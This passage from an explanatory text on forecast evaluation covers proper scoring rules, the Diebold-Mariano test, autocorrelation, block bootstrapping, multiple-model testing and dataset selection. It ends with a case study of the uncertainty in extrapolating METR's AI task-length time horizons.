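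p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)².

Only the last term depends on the stated probability, and it is zero when r = p. Exaggerating or hedging therefore makes the expected score worse.

The rule is no longer proper with absolute differences. If p is 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.42, but stating 1 gives 0.30, so this rule rewards false certainty. Scoring forecasters by how close their coverage is to 90 per cent is also improper, because the absurd intervals described above would get a perfect score.

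The CRPS is proper because it adds up the Brier scores at every threshold. At 100 megawatts, for example, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability that load will be below that level and the outcome, coded as 1 if it was below and 0 if it wasn't. Reporting their true beliefs gives forecasters the best expected score at each threshold, and therefore the best expected total.

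Proper scores reward forecasters for being informative as well as calibrated. Suppose it rains on 30 per cent of days. A forecaster who states a 30 per cent chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated and has an expected Brier score of 0.21. Another who correctly states 10 per cent on three quarters of days and 90 per cent on the rest is also perfectly calibrated, but has a better (lower) expected score of 0.09.

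### Intervals after a change of regime

Developers usually derive intervals from past errors, so they are accurate only while future errors resemble past ones. If the standard deviation of the errors doubles from 10 to 20 megawatts, a 90 per cent interval of ±16.4 megawatts covers only 59 per cent of outcomes. If the standard deviation stays at 10 but a new factory adds 20 megawatts to the load, coverage falls to 36 per cent until the forecaster adjusts. The COVID-19 forecasts described earlier failed in this way when cases were growing.

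Averaging coverage over a long test can make such a failure look smaller. If volatility doubles for the last fifth of the test, overall coverage is still about 84 per cent. Plotting coverage by month would show the drop.

Some methods widen their intervals after each miss and narrow them slightly after each hit. This can restore the right coverage in the long run, but only after the misses have occurred. Other methods estimate the spread from recent errors alone, where a shorter window reacts faster but makes the intervals more erratic. Neither approach can account in December for a factory that will open in January. When a grid operator knows about such an event, a separate forecast for each scenario is more informative than an interval based on last year's errors.

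### The Diebold-Mariano test

The same test data must also show whether one forecaster is really more accurate than another. Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published the standard test in 1995. It works on the difference between the two forecasters' losses for each target, so a hard day that raises both errors has little effect on the comparison. For n forecasts made h steps ahead from successive origins, the steps are:

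1. For each target, subtract forecaster B's loss from forecaster A's. The loss can be the absolute error, the squared error, the CRPS or any other score.
2. Calculate the average difference, m.
3. Calculate the variance of the differences, g₀, and their autocovariances g₁, g₂ and so on up to lag h − 1. An autocovariance is the autocorrelation at that lag multiplied by the variance. Then V = g₀ + 2 × (g₁ + g₂ + … ).
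4. Divide m by its standard error, √(V/n), to get the test statistic.
5. Multiply the statistic by √((n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n) and compare it with Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom.

The last step is a correction that David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed in 1997 because the original test finds too many differences in small samples. The test includes autocovariances because forecasts several steps ahead have overlapping errors. For example, a surprise on Wednesday affects the error of every forecast made before Wednesday for a later day.

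Suppose a bakery compares two forecasters over 40 days. Forecaster A's absolute error averages 1.6 loaves more than Forecaster B's, and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 4 loaves. If the forecasts are for one day ahead, the long-run variance V is 16. If they are for four days ahead and the differences have autocorrelations of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 at lags of one, two and three days, V is 16 × (1 + 2 × 1.2), or 54.4.

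| | One day ahead | Four days ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the average difference | 0.63 | 1.17 |
| Test statistic | 2.53 | 1.37 |
| Correction factor | 0.987 | 0.912 |
| Corrected statistic | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| p-value | 0.02 | 0.22 |

The average difference is the same in both columns, but it is convincing only for the one-day forecasts.

The test compares two sets of forecasts, not the models behind them, and it assumes that the expected difference stays the same throughout. If A is much better before a price shock and much worse afterwards, the average difference may be close to zero and the p-value could be 0.9, even though the forecasts differ greatly in both periods. A plot of the cumulative difference shows such a reversal. In small samples the estimate of V can be negative, so many programs give the higher lags less weight.

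### How autocorrelation shrinks the evidence

Loss differences can be autocorrelated even one step ahead, for example if one forecaster does better in turbulent months. The standard version of the test ignores this at h = 1, because it includes no autocovariances. If the autocorrelation at lag 1 is r and decays geometrically, to r² at lag 2 and r³ at lag 3, the variance of the average is larger than for independent data by a factor of

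1 + 2(r + r² + r³ + …) = (1 + r)/(1 − r).

The effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would give the same precision, is therefore

effective n = n × (1 − r)/(1 + r).

| Lag-1 autocorrelation of the differences | Effective size of a 900-day test |
|---|---|
| 0 | 900 |
| 0.2 | 600 |
| 0.5 | 300 |
| 0.8 | 100 |
| 0.9 | 47 |

With an autocorrelation of 0.5, the true standard error is √3, or 1.73, times as large as for independent days. An analyst who overlooks this might report a test statistic of 2.6 and a p-value of 0.01, when the correct values are 1.5 and 0.13. The size of the error depends on the autocorrelation of the loss differences, not that of the series. A share price has an autocorrelation near 1, but the loss differences between two one-day forecasters of it may be almost independent from day to day.

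Long horizons reduce the evidence much more. A forecaster that issues a 96-hour forecast every hour produces 900 forecasts in less than six weeks, but those weeks contain only about nine non-overlapping 96-hour periods.

Series that share the same weather or holidays provide less information than the same number of independent series. If the loss differences of any two shops on the same day have a correlation of 0.1, 500 shops provide as much information as about 10 independent ones, since 500/(1 + 499 × 0.1) ≈ 9.8.

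By the same arithmetic, a test needs about 7.85 × (standard deviation / difference)² independent observations to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference at the 5 per cent level. For the bakery, with a standard deviation of 4 loaves, detecting a true difference of 0.4 loaves takes about 785 days, or about 2,350 days if the differences have a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.5 with geometric decay.

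### Bootstrapping in blocks

The bootstrap that fev-bench applies to its tasks also works on the days of a test, but drawing individual days at random would destroy the autocorrelation. In the 900-day example, this would make the confidence interval too narrow by a factor of 1.73. A block bootstrap keeps neighbouring days together:

1. Choose a block length, such as 30 days.
2. Draw 30 blocks of consecutive days at random, allowing repeats, and join them into a new 900-day sample.
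3. Calculate the score on this sample.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the scores.

Blocks should be longer than the period over which the differences remain correlated, but short enough to leave many of them. Three blocks of 300 days would give a very unreliable interval. The method also works for scores with no simple formula for the standard error, such as the relative MAE. Each draw must take both forecasters' errors from the same days. With many shops, it should also take the same days for every shop, which preserves the correlation between shops.

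The bootstrap cannot create conditions that the test lacks. If the 900 days contain no recession, neither does any of the artificial samples.

### Origins and training runs

A rolling-origin test from many dates shows how the result varies with the period. Repeating the training with different random seeds shows how it varies with the network's starting weights, and neither test can replace the other. Suppose a network's advantage over a baseline varies between test periods with a standard deviation of 0.6 units, and between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5. A result from one run on one period has a standard error of √(0.6² + 0.5²), or 0.78. Averaging 30 runs on the same period reduces this only to 0.61. Dividing only the spread between runs by √30 gives 0.09, which makes the advantage look far more certain than it is.

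The average score over runs shows what a user can expect from training the network once. If the user will instead combine the forecasts of several runs, the evaluation should score the combined forecasts. The best run's score, as reported for the S&P 500 networks described earlier, doesn't show what to expect in either case.

### Many models

The best of many useless models can look skilled by chance, as the example of directional accuracy showed, and significance tests do not prevent this. If none of 20 models has any advantage and the tests are independent, the chance that at least one reaches the 5 per cent level is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 per cent. A larger dataset does not remove this problem, although Hewamalage and colleagues expect a sufficiently large one to expose a chance win over the naive forecast on a random walk. About one useless model in 20 will still reach the 5 per cent level,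 but its apparent advantage will be smaller.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 20 models would need a p-value below 0.0025. This is too strict when the models are similar and their results rise and fall together. Halbert White's "reality check" accounts for this dependence. It shifts every model's loss differences so that they average zero, resamples the same blocks of days for all models, and records the largest average advantage in each artificial sample. The p-value is the share of samples in which this largest advantage exceeds the best model's actual advantage. The developer has to include every model that was tried, even those the paper leaves out.

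### Chosen datasets

A test on one dataset shows only how the forecasters compare on that dataset. Hewamalage and colleagues criticise papers that pick a handful of series somewhat at random and present plots of the forecasts as proof. In the study cited earlier, first released in December 2024, Roque and colleagues measured how far the choice of datasets can change a ranking. They ranked seven classical and six deep-learning methods by sMAPE on public benchmarks with about 130,000 series. (The paper's text counts 13 datasets, but its table lists 14.) They then looked for the subset of datasets that most favoured each method.

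With three datasets chosen to favour a given method, 54 per cent of the 13 methods could rank first and 92 per cent could rank in the top three. With four datasets, the usual number in published studies, the shares were 46 and 77 per cent, so six methods could truthfully be reported as the best and ten as in the top three. Even with six datasets, 77 per cent could reach the top three.

Some methods gained much more than others from the selection of datasets. Exponential smoothing and the neural network NHITS had the best median ranks overall, but NHITS ranked as low as tenth on some datasets. Two other neural networks, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last. Careful selection could still make Informer rank first on up to five datasets and TCN on up to six.

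These figures show what a determined researcher could achieve, not how often it happens. There are 715 ways to choose four datasets out of 13, and most of them would not put a weak method first. But a researcher can have the same effect unintentionally by dropping one dataset because it is too slow to run, or because the new model "isn't designed for it".

Larger benchmarks have since made selection harder. Fev-bench and TIME, described in the previous section, have about 100 tasks each, and fev-bench's intervals account for how results could vary with a different sample of tasks. These intervals apply to a user's data only if the data resemble the benchmark's. A company with 50 slow-selling products learns more from its own sales data than from a narrow interval based mainly on other kinds of series.

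### Significant but unimportant

With enough data, almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose two forecasters of grid load have MAEs of 10.00 and 9.99 megawatts over 100,000 independent hours, and the hourly differences have a standard deviation of 1 megawatt. The standard error is 0.003, so the p-value is about 0.002. But an improvement of 0.1 per cent may not justify the computing time. In a test of 50 hours, a difference of 1 megawatt with a standard deviation of 5 is not statistically significant, although a true improvement of 10 per cent would be valuable.

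Reporting a confidence interval for the difference avoids both misunderstandings. In the long test, the interval runs from 0.004 to 0.016 megawatts, so the gain is real but tiny. The interval in the short test is about −0.4 to 2.4 megawatts, so the better forecaster could be slightly worse or much better. The company should decide beforehand what difference would justify switching, say 0.3 megawatts. If the whole interval lies between −0.3 and 0.3, the two forecasters are equally good for its purposes, and it can choose the cheaper one. A p-value above 0.05 does not justify treating them as equally good, as the S&P 500 results showed.

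### When curves agree on the past and disagree about the future

All these methods measure uncertainty within the range of the test data. A forecast that extends a trend far beyond that range also depends on the assumed shape of the trend, and a good fit may be no evidence that the shape is right. Measurements by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, illustrate this.

METR estimates the length of task that an AI system can complete, mainly in software. It gives each system about 230 tasks and measures or estimates how long each one takes a skilled human. According to METR's review of its modelling assumptions, it then fits the curve

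chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time for the task and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The system's 50 per cent time horizon is h, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Plotting the horizons against release dates gives a trend, which METR summarises as a doubling time.

A 2026 analysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth curves to these results. In the linear version, ability rises steadily and the horizon grows exponentially. The quadratic curve accelerates, the power law can speed up or slow down, and the saturating curve levels off. All four fitted about equally well, as measured by their predictions of left-out results and by their Brier scores. But they gave very different dates for when the horizon will reach a month and 125 years of human work (average estimates, with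 95 per cent intervals in brackets):

| Growth curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 to May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 to Oct 2033) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 to Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 to Jan 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 to Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 to Mar 2032) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

The linear and quadratic averages for 125 years each lie outside the other curve's 95 per cent interval. Each interval is valid only if its curve is the right one, so publishing a single row would omit most of the uncertainty. Leave-one-out cross-validation does not help to choose between the curves, because it tests how well they fill gaps in the existing data rather than how well they extrapolate.

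A METR researcher objected that the analysis used only recent AI systems, and that data going back to 2019 would probably favour the linear curve or a slightly accelerating power law. When the analysis added the older data, the four curves still had similar scores, although a single smooth trend fit a visible kink in the data poorly.

A longer record therefore did not settle the question. In a note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) gives an even wider range for another forecast, from the AI Futures timelines model. Changing one parameter, which controls how fast growth accelerates, can move the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050.

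### How certain are the measurements themselves?

The time horizons used to fit the trend are also uncertain. METR calculates confidence intervals by bootstrapping families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR notes that comparisons between AI systems are somewhat more precise, because the systems tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks.

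METR's review also tests how much its choices matter, mostly using Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours:

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50 per cent horizon |
|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the test | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent systems |
| Using only private tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5 to 10% for others |
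| Errors in the human task times | Perhaps 30% lower for the best systems, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |

The confidence intervals include only the first of these, though most reasonable alternatives still gave results inside them. Fitting a curve can have strange effects. In one experiment, METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes, better than it really did, and the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve too shallow, so it extended further into long tasks, where there are few data to constrain it.

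Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, replaces this fixed shape with a flexible curve and reports better predictions on several proper scoring rules. Task difficulty for AI hardly changes as human completion time rises from 2 to 30 minutes, so moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

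The doubling time is more robust than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same number moves the trend up or down without changing its slope. The slope could change if METR used stronger people to time the harder tasks, but the analysis could not test this.

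But the choice of tasks can affect the slope. When METR (2026) introduced a larger set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, while its estimate since 2019 stayed at about 196 days.

Assuming steady exponential growth, the four-curve analysis estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months on the larger set of tasks (95 per cent interval 3.7 to 5.1 months). In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues conclude that public AI systems are quickly gaining the abilities that matter for AI research, and that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

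Small differences in the doubling time lead to larger differences in forecast dates. From Opus 4.6's 12 hours, reaching a month of human work (167 hours) takes about 3.8 doublings. That would take about 16 months at 4.3 months per doubling, or 25 months at METR's older estimate of one doubling every six to seven months. Reaching 125 years of work would take about five years at the faster rate and eight at the slower one.

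Even a forecast with stated probabilities can be hard to score in these conditions. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) revisits a January forecast that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of less than 15 and a 20 per cent chance of more than 40. By March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. But the 95 per cent interval for that measurement, 5.3 to 66 hours, contains Cotra's whole range from 15 to 40 hours, so the measurement could not settle whether the forecast was too low. To be scored fairly, a forecaster has to specify in advance which measurement will count as the outcome.
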